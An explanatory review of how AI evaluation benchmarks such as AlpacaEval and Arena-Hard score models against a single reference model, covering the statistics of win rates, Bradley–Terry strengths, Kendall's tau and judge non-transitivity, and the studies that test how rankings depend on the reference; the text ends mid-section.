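# How reliable is calibrating AI evaluations against a single reference, across models of different capability?

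## What is single-reference calibration, and why is it used?

Single-reference calibration interprets AI evaluation scores relative to one fixed point, most often a particular language model that every other model is compared with. AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots, works this way. The model under test and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo both answer 805 instructions of the kind people give chatbots, and a language model acting as judge chooses between their answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a win rate of 40.4% against GPT-4 Turbo, after a correction for answer length.

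The 40.4% means that, according to this judge, Claude 3 Opus did somewhat worse than GPT-4 Turbo on these instructions. But people mostly use such numbers to compare a model with others it wasn't tested against directly. Alpaca 7B, a much smaller and weaker model, won 5.9% against GPT-4 Turbo. The judge never saw answers from Claude 3 Opus and Alpaca 7B side by side, so any claim about how far apart they are depends on their separate comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. The same is true of a later, much stronger model that wins, say, 95%. Even an accurate 40.4% would not show that these indirect comparisons are reliable for models far weaker or stronger than the reference.

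### Three forms of the practice

AlpacaEval compares each model with one fixed opponent, a reference model that papers also call the anchor or the baseline. Everything the evaluator learns about a model comes from those comparisons.

The reference can also be the model whose answers are used to measure a judge's error rates. Evaluators can estimate how often a judge makes mistakes by having people label a sample of answers. Suppose people label one model's answers and find that the judge accepts 90% of the right answers but also 20% of the wrong ones. An evaluator can use those two rates to correct the judge's raw score for that model. Because human labels are expensive, evaluators may reuse the same rates for later models, whose corrected scores then depend on the first model's answers.

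The reference can also be a fixed point on a scale. If an evaluator sets one familiar model at 100 and measures others relative to it, the scale is fixed at only one point. The size of a unit is still undefined, as on a thermometer marked only with the freezing point. Safety judgements can have the same structure. A developer shows that a safeguard holds for one system, or that the system's risks are acceptable, and then uses that finding as the known point from which to judge a more capable successor.

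In all of these, a measurement made at one level of capability is used at other levels. Calibration here means establishing what a reading stands for, as when someone calibrates a kitchen scale. In machine learning, the word more commonly describes how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence turn out to be right. A model could be perfectly calibrated in that sense and still get a misleading score because the evaluator chose an unsuitable reference.

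### Judges, win rates and strength scores

A judge is a language model that grades answers or says which of two answers is better. For Arena-Hard, another widely used benchmark, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*) tell the judge to write its own solution first, then compare the two answers and rate them on a five-point scale from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. The judge does this twice for each prompt, with the answers in swapped positions, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first or second. The 500 prompts therefore produce 1,000 judgements per model.

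The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer to the reference model's, with a tie usually counting as half a win. It runs from 0% to 100%, a reference scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 40% into 60%. Dubois and colleagues designed their length correction to preserve these properties. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) explains that Arena-Hard counts a strong preference as three wins and a slight one as a single win. A score of 40% on Arena-Hard would therefore be a different quantity from 40% on AlpacaEval, even if both used the same reference model.

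A win rate also reflects the judge's biases, and AlpacaEval's judge favors long answers. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues asked it to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fitted a regression with separate terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and it also raised Claude 3 Opus's win rate from 29.0% to 40.4%.

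A judge's verdicts on individual prompts can vary more between runs than its overall score does. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the same pairs of answers, from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, three times with identical settings. The overall score moved by about one point, but between any two runs, about 21% of the prompts on average switched between a win and a tie or loss. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the win rate describes the whole set of prompts but is a poor guide to any one of them.

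To get from win rates to a claim about two models that never met, evaluators need a formula. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength *s*ᵢ and sets

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*s*ⱼ)).

Only differences in strength matter, so we can set the reference's strength to zero. Claude 3 Opus's win rate of 40.4% then corresponds to a strength of −0.39, and Alpaca 7B's 5.9% to −2.77. The gap of 2.38 implies that Claude 3 Opus would beat Alpaca 7B on about 92% of prompts. That may well be right, but it is inferred from the formula, since no judge compared the two models.

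With a single reference, the Bradley–Terry model cannot improve on the ranking given by win rates, because each model's strength depends only on its own record against the reference. Bradley–Terry is more useful when each model faces many opponents, as on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Both settings assume transitivity, which for a single reference means that a model that beats the reference should also beat any model the reference beats. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, accept that judges violate this assumption on individual prompts, but rely on it holding well enough on average across a benchmark.

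To find out whether a single reference has put models in the right order, researchers need a better ranking to hold it against. They use either a full pairwise ranking, in which the judge compares every model with every other, or the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's τ. Take four models whose full pairwise ranking is A, B, C, D, and suppose that a reference gives the order A, C, B, D. Four models make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five of them and disagree on one (B and C), so

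τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. Ties need a slightly longer formula, which Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, write as

τ = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *T*)(*P* + *Q* + *U*)),

where *P* and *Q* count the pairs on which the rankings agree and disagree, and *T* and *U* count the ties in each ranking. If the reference had left B and C level instead of reversing them, τ would be 5/√30, or about 0.91.

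Twenty-two models make 231 pairs, so if there are no ties, a τ of 0.90 means that about 12 pairs are in the wrong order. τ doesn't measure how large the mistakes are, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers it by the same amount whether they are close or far apart in quality.

### Why evaluators accept one reference

Evaluators use a single reference mainly because it requires far fewer comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Comparing all the models with one reference takes 22 × 750 = 16,500 comparisons (including the reference's pairing with itself), while comparing every model with every other takes 231 × 750 = 173,250, more than ten times as many. They ran the full set with five different judges, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. That is reasonable for a study of the method but hard to justify each time someone wants to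 test a new model.

The gap widens as a leaderboard grows, because the number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of models. Adding a twenty-third model requires 750 comparisons against the reference, or 16,500 against every other model. Li and colleagues put the price of evaluating one model on Arena-Hard at $20, down from $25 in the post that launched the benchmark, LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). Human voting on Chatbot Arena takes more than 10,000 prompts per model, and both works list its cost only as very high.

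Using a single reference may save no judgements when very few models are compared. Three models form three pairs, so comparing them all with one another takes as many judgements as comparing each with an outside reference, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise evaluators to skip the reference in that case. They also describe cases where a single reference is the right design. For example, someone testing a new training method wants to know how the model trained with it compares with models from similar existing methods, so the new model is the natural reference. The results do not support conclusions about how those other models compare with each other.

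Using a fixed opponent also keeps existing scores stable as models are added. Dubois and colleagues fitted their length correction separately for each model so that adding a new model to the leaderboard would not change any published score. In a ranking fitted jointly to all pairs, each new set of results can slightly change the other models' estimated strengths.

The resulting rankings agreed well with human judgments. On 20 models that appeared on both Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, Li and colleagues found a Kendall's τ of 0.80 between Arena-Hard and the human ranking, and 0.78 for the length-corrected AlpacaEval. MT-Bench, an older benchmark without a fixed opponent, reached 0.64. Ignoring ties, 0.80 means that about 19 of 190 pairs were in the wrong order, a respectable result for $20 a model. But this figure is an average over models of very different quality, and many of the pairs were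 easy to order. Adoption was widespread despite this limitation. According to Xu and colleagues, more than 90% of recent work on preference optimisation (training a model on pairs of better and worse answers) reported results from AlpacaEval alone.

### Which references the benchmarks chose

AlpacaEval began in 2023 with text-davinci-003 as its reference, an OpenAI model that soon fell far behind newer ones. On the early leaderboard, which is still on the package's PyPI page, GPT-4 wins 95.3% of the time and Alpaca 7B 26.5%. AlpacaEval 2.0 changed the reference to GPT-4 Turbo, and their raw win rates fell to 23.6% and 2.6%. GPT-4 itself had not become worse, but we can't attribute the whole drop to the stronger reference because the judge also changed, from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. The new reference also made weaker models harder to compare. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth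 Translation* (2024) gave its AlpacaEval 2.0 results little weight because its models' win rates were too close together.

Arena-Hard went through much the same cycle in less time. It started in April 2024 with GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, as its reference. By that November, the leaderboard in LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* had OpenAI's o1-mini at 92.0% and o1-preview at 90.4%, which left little room for higher scores. Version 2.0 has two references, o3-mini for the hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. The result tables in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) show each at exactly 50.0% on its part of the benchmark.

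Xu and colleagues describe WildBench's pairwise score as the average of three separate comparisons, against GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B Chat, instead of a comparison against a single reference. Those models differ widely in strength, scoring about 83%, 42% and 12% on the first Arena-Hard leaderboard.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 805 | text-davinci-003 |
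| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo (1106 preview) |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | 500 | o3-mini |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing | 250 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| WildBench, pairwise score | 1,024 | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B Chat, averaged |

A model's score can vary widely with the benchmark version and the type of prompt. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a win rate of 86.4% on the first Arena-Hard, but on version 2.0 its win rate was 27.4% on hard prompts and 47.2% on creative writing. All three figures are corrected for style. The reference, the prompts and the judge all changed between versions, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them, and it doesn't show that the model got worse.

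Older references also remain in use. In October 2026, Yorke was still running the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 against the January 2025 version of o3-mini. In mid-2026, the documentation of the evaluation toolkit EvalScope still listed GPT-4 Turbo as the reference for AlpacaEval, and EvalScope also offered the first Arena-Hard with GPT-4-0314. The public AlpacaEval leaderboard has apparently not been updated since 27 December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry by the software vendor Klu. Some researchers choose their own reference. *SPARD* (2026), a paper on training methods, reports win rates on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0 with o1 as the reference and GPT-4o as the judge. Those win rates can't be compared directly with scores against Gemini 2.0 Flash, although both are reported under the same benchmark name.

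## Why should a reference work less well for models far from its own level?

A benchmark that keeps the same reference for years will eventually include models far above it, and a leaderboard with small models will include some far below. In both cases the win rate against the reference gets close to 0% or 100%, where it barely changes even between models that differ considerably. We can use the Bradley–Terry model to calculate how much resolution an evaluator loses this way, and to show that some errors must have a different cause.

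### How resolution falls with distance

Written in terms of *d*, the gap in strength between the evaluated model and the reference, the evaluated model's win probability is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)).

Equivalently, *d* is the natural logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), so the gap is in log-odds units. A gap of 0 means a 50% win rate, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 4 means 98%.

Two things determine how much one comparison tells us about *d*. One is how strongly the win probability responds to a change in strength. Differentiating the formula gives a slope of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the models are level and shrinks towards zero as they move apart. The other is the randomness of a single verdict, whose variance is also *p*(1 − *p*). Statisticians define the information in one comparison as the squared slope divided by the variance:

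[*p*(1 − *p*)]² / [*p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*(1 − *p*).

As the gap between a model and the reference grows, verdicts become more predictable and therefore less noisy, but the slope of the win rate against the gap flattens faster than the noise shrinks. After *n* comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(*n* *p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's probability of beating the reference, so a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100/(*p*(1 − *p*)) comparisons.

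| Gap (log-odds units) | Win rate of the stronger model | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 | Standard error with 805 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | about 950 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | about 5,660 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | about 40,500 | 0.71 |

A reference loses as much precision by being too strong as by being too weak, and the loss is mild at first. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are enough for a standard error of about 0.1 when the gap between the model and the reference is 2, but at a gap of 4 an evaluator needs seven times as many for the same precision.

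If two models are 0.2 units apart, the better one would win 55% of direct comparisons. With a reference level with the weaker model, we expect about 403 wins for the weaker model and 443 for the stronger on 805 prompts, a difference of 40. If the reference is instead 4 units above the weaker model, the expected numbers of wins are 14.5 and 17.6, a difference of about 3. Assuming the verdicts are independent, the difference of 40 is twice its standard deviation, and the better model would come out behind in only about 2% of runs. The difference with the distant reference is little more than half its standard deviation, and the better model would come out behind in about 29% of runs. The evaluator would need more than 10,000 prompts with the distant reference to be as sure of the order as with the level one.

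Gaps of this size do occur. GPT-4's 95.3% against text-davinci-003 on the first AlpacaEval leaderboard corresponds to a gap of 3.0, and Alpaca 7B's raw 2.6% against GPT-4 Turbo corresponds to −3.6. At a gap of 6, more extreme than either, the weaker model would win about two prompts in 805. It would have a 14% chance of winning none, in which case the Bradley–Terry model could not assign it a finite strength. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu et al.) describes the limiting case, in which the reference is so much stronger than two test models that the judge prefers its answer on every prompt. Both models then score 0%, and the evaluator can't tell which is better.

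OpenAI's o3 comes close to this on a large share of Arena-Hard v2.0. It was the strongest of the 22 models that Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared, and with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, it beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts. If only wins and losses count, those prompts don't help rank the other 21 models. The researchers also calculated how many prompts an evaluator needs to detect a small advantage, where one model does better on 55% of the prompts that separate two models. The evaluator needs 617 prompts if every prompt separates them. With o3 as the reference, fewer than half do on average, so the evaluator needs 1,372, nearly twice as many as the benchmark contains.

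### Noise and bias

The problems described so far come from noise, which more data reduces. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, the win rate against any reference would rise steadily with a model's strength, so every reference would give the right order with enough prompts. A badly chosen reference would only require more of them. A ranking can stay wrong however many prompts the evaluator adds only if the underlying win rates depart from the formula. This departure is a bias, and it may differ from one reference to another.

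Some departures distort the distances between models but not their order. Suppose a judge picks the worse answer on 5% of prompts for reasons unrelated to quality. No model can then score above 95% or below 5%, and models near either limit look more alike than they are. The order would still be right with unlimited data, but the errors also add noise. In the example above, with the reference 4 units away, the chance of ranking the two models wrongly would rise from 29% to about 39%.

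Distance from the reference also magnifies any existing bias. The slope *p*(1 − *p*) converts a change in strength into a change in win rate, so an evaluator estimating strength from win rates has to divide by it. If a quirk of the judge adds one percentage point to a model's win rate, about eight prompts in 805, it raises the model's estimated strength by 0.04 when the model is level with the reference. When the model is 4 units below the reference, the same eight prompts raise the estimate by 0.45, more than twice the real difference between the two models in the example. Adding prompts doesn't help, because the extra point remains in a larger sample.

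Both effects may have influenced the results in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), which reports direct comparisons among 20 models with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The top five models all have win rates between 93% and 95% against the weakest, Vicuna 13B. Yi-Large scores 95% and Llama 3.1 405B scores 94%. From these scores, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that Yi-Large would win about 55% of direct comparisons with Llama, or at most 60% allowing for rounding. It won 69%. Sampling noise could account for part of the discrepancy, since standard errors are large that far from the reference. But an evaluator who had used only Vicuna as the reference would have concluded that the two models were nearly equal.

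### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

The usual explanation for bias that changes the order of models is that the judge's preferences are non-transitive, meaning that it prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors. No assignment of one strength score per model can reproduce such a cycle. If B is the only reference, A wins and C loses, so the evaluator ranks A above C, even though the judge would prefer C if it compared them directly.

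Even a consistent judge can produce cycles between models. For example, a benchmark could have equal numbers of coding, mathematics and writing prompts, with a judge that always ranks three models A > B > C on coding, B > C > A on mathematics and C > A > B on writing. Its ranking is transitive on every prompt, yet A beats B on two thirds of the prompts, B beats C on two thirds, and C beats A on two thirds. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would not change this.

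Xu, Ruis and colleagues measured how often real judges behave like this. (This is not the Xu of *The Progress Illusion*.) They took 20 models that appeared on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, ranging from Vicuna 13B to GPT-4o, and used AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and judging prompt. The judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. They counted an instruction as non-transitive for a trio of models if the three results were logically inconsistent, for example if A beat B, B beat C, and A only tied with C.

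They chose four trios of models with different gaps in capability, and tried judges of different strength. The table gives the share of instructions with inconsistent results.

| Trio | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-4o mini as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large gaps (GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B) | 4.0% | 3.4% | 21.4% |
| Large gap, then small (GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet) | 6.0% | 3.6% | 22.5% |
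| Small gap, then large (Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B) | 4.0% | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Two small gaps (Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4) | 8.5% | 3.6% | 20.9% |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, inconsistency was about twice as common among closely matched models as among widely spaced ones. With GPT-4o mini, the rate hardly varied. But a finer measure, which compares each observed preference with the one implied by the other two pairs, was highest for the closely matched trio with both judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo was inconsistent on more than a fifth of instructions whatever the gap. The researchers suggest that it couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones and that its choices mostly reflected its biases.

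These rates depend heavily on how ties are treated. When the researchers dropped the tie band, GPT-4 Turbo's rate fell from 8.5% to 2.9%, and from 4.0% to 0.25% for the widely spaced trio, so most of the violations involved a near-tie rather than a full cycle. The order of the answers also played a large part. Of the 68 violations in the closely matched trio, 67 were on instructions where swapping the answers reversed at least one of the judge's three verdicts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues argue that the judge's shifting criteria are a second cause, since a few violations remained where position made no difference. In the closely matched trio, only one instruction fits that description. Their tests of other prompts support the argument better, because asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing made its verdicts less sensitive to position but increased violations from 68 to 153.

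Low averages can also hide a lot of inconsistency on individual items. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar analysed judges' ratings on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries. They found that average rates of transitivity violation were only 0.8% to 4.1%, but 33% to 67% of the documents had at least one three-way cycle among their summaries. For a leaderboard, these cycles matter only if they don't cancel out when the evaluator averages over hundreds of prompts.

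In the 20-model experiment, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no trio of models whose overall win rates formed a cycle. One appeared when they reduced the procedure to a single judgement per pair in random order. Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B. This is fairly good support for Don-Yehiya and colleagues' premise that violations of transitivity on single prompts largely average out, at least when the evaluator judges each pair in both orders.

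Even when there are no cycles among models, a ranking can depend on the reference because the sizes of the win rates may be inconsistent. For example, GPT-4 Turbo (the November 2023 version) and GPT-4o each won 50% against the other. If they are equally strong, their win rates against any third model should be equal. But GPT-4o ranks slightly ahead when the reference is Llama 3 70B (68% to 67%), and GPT-4 Turbo ranks ahead when it is Claude 3 Opus (72% to 68%).

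The four-point difference against Claude 3 Opus suggests bias, but noise could also have produced it. Its standard error is about 2.3 points if we treat every verdict as an independent win or loss. The true standard error is probably smaller, since both models answered the same instructions and the judge gave graded preferences. Noise also affects the study's most striking result. The researchers ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the reference, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking. On average, 61% of models kept their position between any two rankings. Models that are almost equally good will swap places from sampling noise alone, even with a perfectly transitive judge, so these percentages combine noise and bias in unknown proportions.

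Violations were most common when models were close together, so the results also don't support cycles as a simple explanation for why distant references fail. A more distant reference makes outright inconsistency rarer, but it also reduces the information in each comparison and magnifies any remaining bias. A test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues bears on which of these two effects matters more. They ranked models on samples of 50 to 750 prompts. Averaged over all references, agreement with the human ranking improved with sample size and nearly matched that of the full pairwise ranking at around 600 prompts. With o3 as the reference, agreement stayed far behind. That looks like bias, but they estimate that detecting a small advantage with o3 as the reference takes 1,372 prompts, so 750 are too few to rule out noise.

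### Tournaments in place of a fixed opponent

As a remedy, Xu, Ruis and colleagues propose replacing the fixed reference with a full pairwise ranking, which they call a round-robin tournament, scored with the Bradley–Terry model. A quirk in how the judge treats one pairing then affects only one of a model's 19 results.

They compared the tournament ranking with Chatbot Arena's style-corrected human ranking. Kendall's τ was 0.684, compared with 0.632 for AlpacaEval's single-reference ranking. With AlpacaEval's length correction applied to both, the figures were 0.863 and 0.821. Ignoring ties, the tournament reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs, out of 190, from 35 to 30 without the length correction, and from 17 to 13 with it. The length correction alone reduced the single-reference ranking's wrong pairs from 35 to 17, so in this experiment correcting one known bias of the judge improved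 the ranking far more than adding 18 opponents per model. The researchers point out that human voters also have biases, so perfect agreement with them may not be the right target.

Evaluators turned to a single reference because a round robin requires so many comparisons. Xu, Ruis and colleagues therefore designed a tournament that needs fewer, called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM) after the Swiss system in chess, where players meet opponents with similar scores. A new model first plays a randomly chosen model that already has a rank. The evaluator estimates the new model's strength from that result, matches it with the model whose estimated strength is closest, updates the estimate, and repeats. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of ranked models. A twenty-first model would face five opponents instead of 20, which on AlpacaEval's instructions means 4,025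 pairs of answers instead of 16,100.

In 2,000 random trials at each of several leaderboard sizes, SWIM agreed with the human ranking almost exactly as well as the full round robin did, and both did better than AlpacaEval. This comparison did not use the length correction. The information formula may explain why so few opponents are enough. After the first match or two, the new model mostly plays opponents near its own level, where each comparison has an information value of up to 0.25. An opponent 4 units away would provide about a fourteenth of that.

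Neither tournament removes non-transitivity. The Bradley–Terry model still gives each model a single score, which, as Xu, Ruis and colleagues acknowledge, assumes that preferences between models are transitive. If A, B and C form a cycle, the tournament averages over it and gives them similar scores. The researchers consider this good enough for ranking because cycles between models were very rare in their data, and they leave multidimensional models of ability to future work.

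### A reference that is too similar

The formula alone implies that the ideal reference is exactly as strong as the evaluated model. For two models of similar strength, it would be best to use one as the reference for the other. Comparing them directly measures the gap between them as precisely as comparing each with a third model of the same strength, but needs only a quarter as many judgements, because the evaluator estimates one gap instead of two.

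However, the formula assumes that the judge's verdicts still reflect quality when the difference is small. *The Progress Illusion* describes a case where they may not. If the evaluated model and the reference come from the same base model and differ only slightly in training, their answers may be so alike that the judge can't tell which is better, or neither may be better. The win rate is then near 50%, and many of the individual verdicts depend on the judge's habits.

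The position tests by Xu, Ruis and colleagues suggest how this happens, although their closely matched models came from three different companies. When the answers swapped places, GPT-4 Turbo kept its preference on only 59% to 62% of instructions for the pairs among Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. On the rest, its preference depended on the order of the answers or random variation. All three verdicts in this trio were stable on 217 of the 805 instructions, compared with 352 for the widely spaced trio. Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of coming first, but it can't recover a preference the judge never had. A reference at the same level as the evaluated model therefore gives the most information only if the two models' answers differ in ways the judge can detect.

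## How much does the ranking of models depend on the reference model?

If a distant reference loses precision and magnifies bias, changing the reference should change the ranking, and the references furthest from the evaluated models should give the worst rankings. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested 20 references while keeping the models and the judge the same, but they measured how much the 20 rankings differed, not which was most accurate. Two other studies measured accuracy, and their results only partly agree.

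### Human votes against one reference at a time

Xu, Gaur and colleagues first used human votes instead of a language-model judge. Chatbot Arena has released about 55,000 of these votes on pairs drawn from 64 models. For each of the ten models with the most votes, the researchers kept only the votes that involved that model, which gave them ten single-reference benchmarks. They ranked models by their win rate against each reference and compared the result with the official Chatbot Arena ranking, which uses the votes on all pairs.

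| Reference | Votes | Votes per opponent, if spread evenly | τ with the official ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1 | 4,136 | 66 | 0.583 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 6,165 | 98 | 0.575 |
| Vicuna 33B | 3,720 | 59 | 0.547 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4,122 | 65 | 0.538 |
| Claude 1 | 3,978 | 63 | 0.517 |
| Vicuna 13B | 3,448 | 55 | 0.501 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3,545 | 56 | 0.497 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 7,083 | 112 | 0.470 |
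| Claude 2.1 | 5,583 | 89 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 7,387 | 117 | 0.399 |

None of the ten references produced a ranking close to the official one. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.583 means that about 21% of model pairs are in the wrong order, and a τ of 0.399 means about 30%. GPT-4 Turbo, the reference AlpacaEval uses, had the lowest agreement with the official ranking.

To test whether a reference ranks models more accurately when they are near its own level, the researchers divided the models into four tiers of 16 by official score. For each tier, they calculated the rank error, which is the average number of places between a model's rank according to the single reference and its official rank. For example, if a reference swaps the middle two models in a group of four, the errors are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the rank error is half a place. Ranking 16 models at random would give a rank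 error of about 5.3 places.

GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rank error of any reference for ranking models in the top tier, its own tier, but it did badly in the other tiers. The best reference for the bottom tier came from the tier just above it. Both results fit the idea that a reference works best for models near its own level.

However, each pair had few votes. If a reference's votes were spread evenly over its 63 opponents, each pair would have between 55 and 117, compared with 805 judgements on AlpacaEval. For evenly matched models, the standard error of the win rate would be 6.7 percentage points with 55 votes and 4.6 with 117. In the earlier example of two models 0.2 log-odds units apart, even a reference at their level would put them in the wrong order about 30% of the time with 55 votes per pair and 22% with 117, compared with 2% on AlpacaEval.

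We can also estimate how much this noise would disturb the whole ranking. Suppose the models' true strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.47 log-odds units, which is how widely human voters' ratings spread the 20 references in the study's second experiment. If the estimated strengths have a standard error of *s*, their correlation with the true strengths is

ρ = 0.47 / √(0.47² + *s*²),

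and for bell-shaped distributions the expected Kendall's τ is

τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ.

If the reference is at about the same level as the other models, 55 votes per pair give an *s* of 0.27 and a τ of about 0.67, while 117 votes give an *s* of 0.18 and a τ of about 0.76. Noise alone would therefore produce a large part of the disagreement, but not a τ as low as 0.40. GPT-4 Turbo did worst even though it had the most votes of the ten.

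One possible explanation is that the votes were spread very unevenly. The paper gives only the total for each reference, and notes that some models may never have been compared with a given reference. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Mixtral, which are among the four worst references, came out in the last two months of 2023, later than the other seven. They would have few or no votes against models that Chatbot Arena had already withdrawn. (The paper says that Chatbot Arena released the votes in June 2023, which can't be right if they include these three models.) Uneven votes could also have produced the result by tier. If GPT-4 Turbo was mostly compared with other strong models, using it as the reference would rank those models more accurately simply because there were more votes. The human votes therefore support the claim that references work best near their own level, but they can't separate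 the effect of a small capability gap from the effect of a larger sample.

### Twenty references on AlpacaEval

The second experiment avoids this problem because it uses the same 805 prompts for every pairing. Xu, Gaur and colleagues compared 46 models with each of 20 references, keeping AlpacaEval's instructions and judge. That makes 920 pairings and about 740,000 comparisons. They again measured agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, and sorted the references into four tiers by that agreement.

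| Tier of the reference | References | Average τ | Lowest and highest τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | 5 | 0.745 | 0.731 to 0.771 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.752 | 0.728 to 0.795 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.742 | 0.723 to 0.755 |
| 4 (weakest) | 3 | 0.705 | 0.673 to 0.725 |

The top three tiers have almost the same average τ, and the fourth's is only a little lower. Of the 1,035 pairs among the 46 models, an average Tier 2 reference puts about 128 in the wrong order and an average Tier 4 reference about 153. Much of this difference comes from one small model, ChatGLM2-6B, which had the lowest τ. Without it, Tier 4 would average 0.721. The choice of reference within a tier could matter more than the choice of tier. In Tier 2, for example, τ was 0.795 with Yi 34B as the reference and 0.728 with Mistral Large.

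The rank errors are harder to explain, because references from Tier 4, the weakest, had the lowest errors on every tier, even the strongest, but also the lowest overall τ. This could happen if the rank error counts only the order within a tier, since a reference could order each tier fairly well and still misorder models from different tiers. The paper's results for closely matched pairs fit this explanation. But Tier 4 contains only three references, so its results may reflect those particular models more than their level of capability.

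The researchers conclude that they have no clear strategy for choosing a reference for a given tier. This is hard to reconcile with their abstract's claim that single-reference evaluators perform well only within particular capability ranges. The claim has some support from the human votes and very little from the AlpacaEval results.

Repeating the noise calculation with 805 prompts makes the small differences between tiers less surprising. A level reference would give a τ of about 0.91, and one 2 log-odds units away would give about 0.86. The strongest and weakest of the 20 references are 348 points apart on Chatbot Arena's scale, or 2 log-odds units, so few of the comparisons involve the extreme gaps at which a reference loses most of its information. This is only a rough guide, because the gaps may be wider in the judge's verdicts than in human votes. But the actual values of τ are all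 below 0.80, which suggests that much of the error has a cause common to every reference, most likely that the judge and the voters prefer different answers.

AlpacaEval's official reference, GPT-4 Turbo, may even have done better than the alternatives. The paper describes it as one of the 20 references but doesn't list its individual result. Elsewhere, the paper gives a τ of 0.815 for AlpacaEval 2.0 without the length correction, higher than for any of the 20 listed references. If the two calculations cover similar models, GPT-4 Turbo did better than all 20 with AlpacaEval's judge, even though it was the worst of ten references with human voters. GPT-4 Turbo is also AlpacaEval's judge, so the good result might not carry over to a different judge.

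Xu, Gaur and colleagues also looked separately at the three references that WildBench averages. On 21 models, τ was 0.890 with Claude 3 Haiku as the only reference and 0.852 with either GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2 70B. Haiku is the middle of the three in strength, but its advantage is only about four of the 210 model pairs, and using it can still put a pair in the wrong order. Human voters rated Gemini 1.5 Flash slightly above Llama 3 70B. Measured against GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini scored −11.3 and Llama −18.4 on WildBench's scale, where 0 means level with the reference, which matches the voters' order. Measured against Haiku, Gemini scored 27.2 and Llama 30.1, which reverses it. Llama's lead was larger still against Llama 2 70B.

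### Twenty-two references and five judges

Don-Yehiya and colleagues provide clearer evidence that the reference's level matters. They used each of their 22 models in turn as the reference on Arena-Hard v2.0, with five open-weight judges. They compared each resulting ranking with the human ranking and with the same judge's full pairwise ranking. In the second comparison, the judge, prompts and answers are the same, so any disagreement comes from using one opponent instead of 21.

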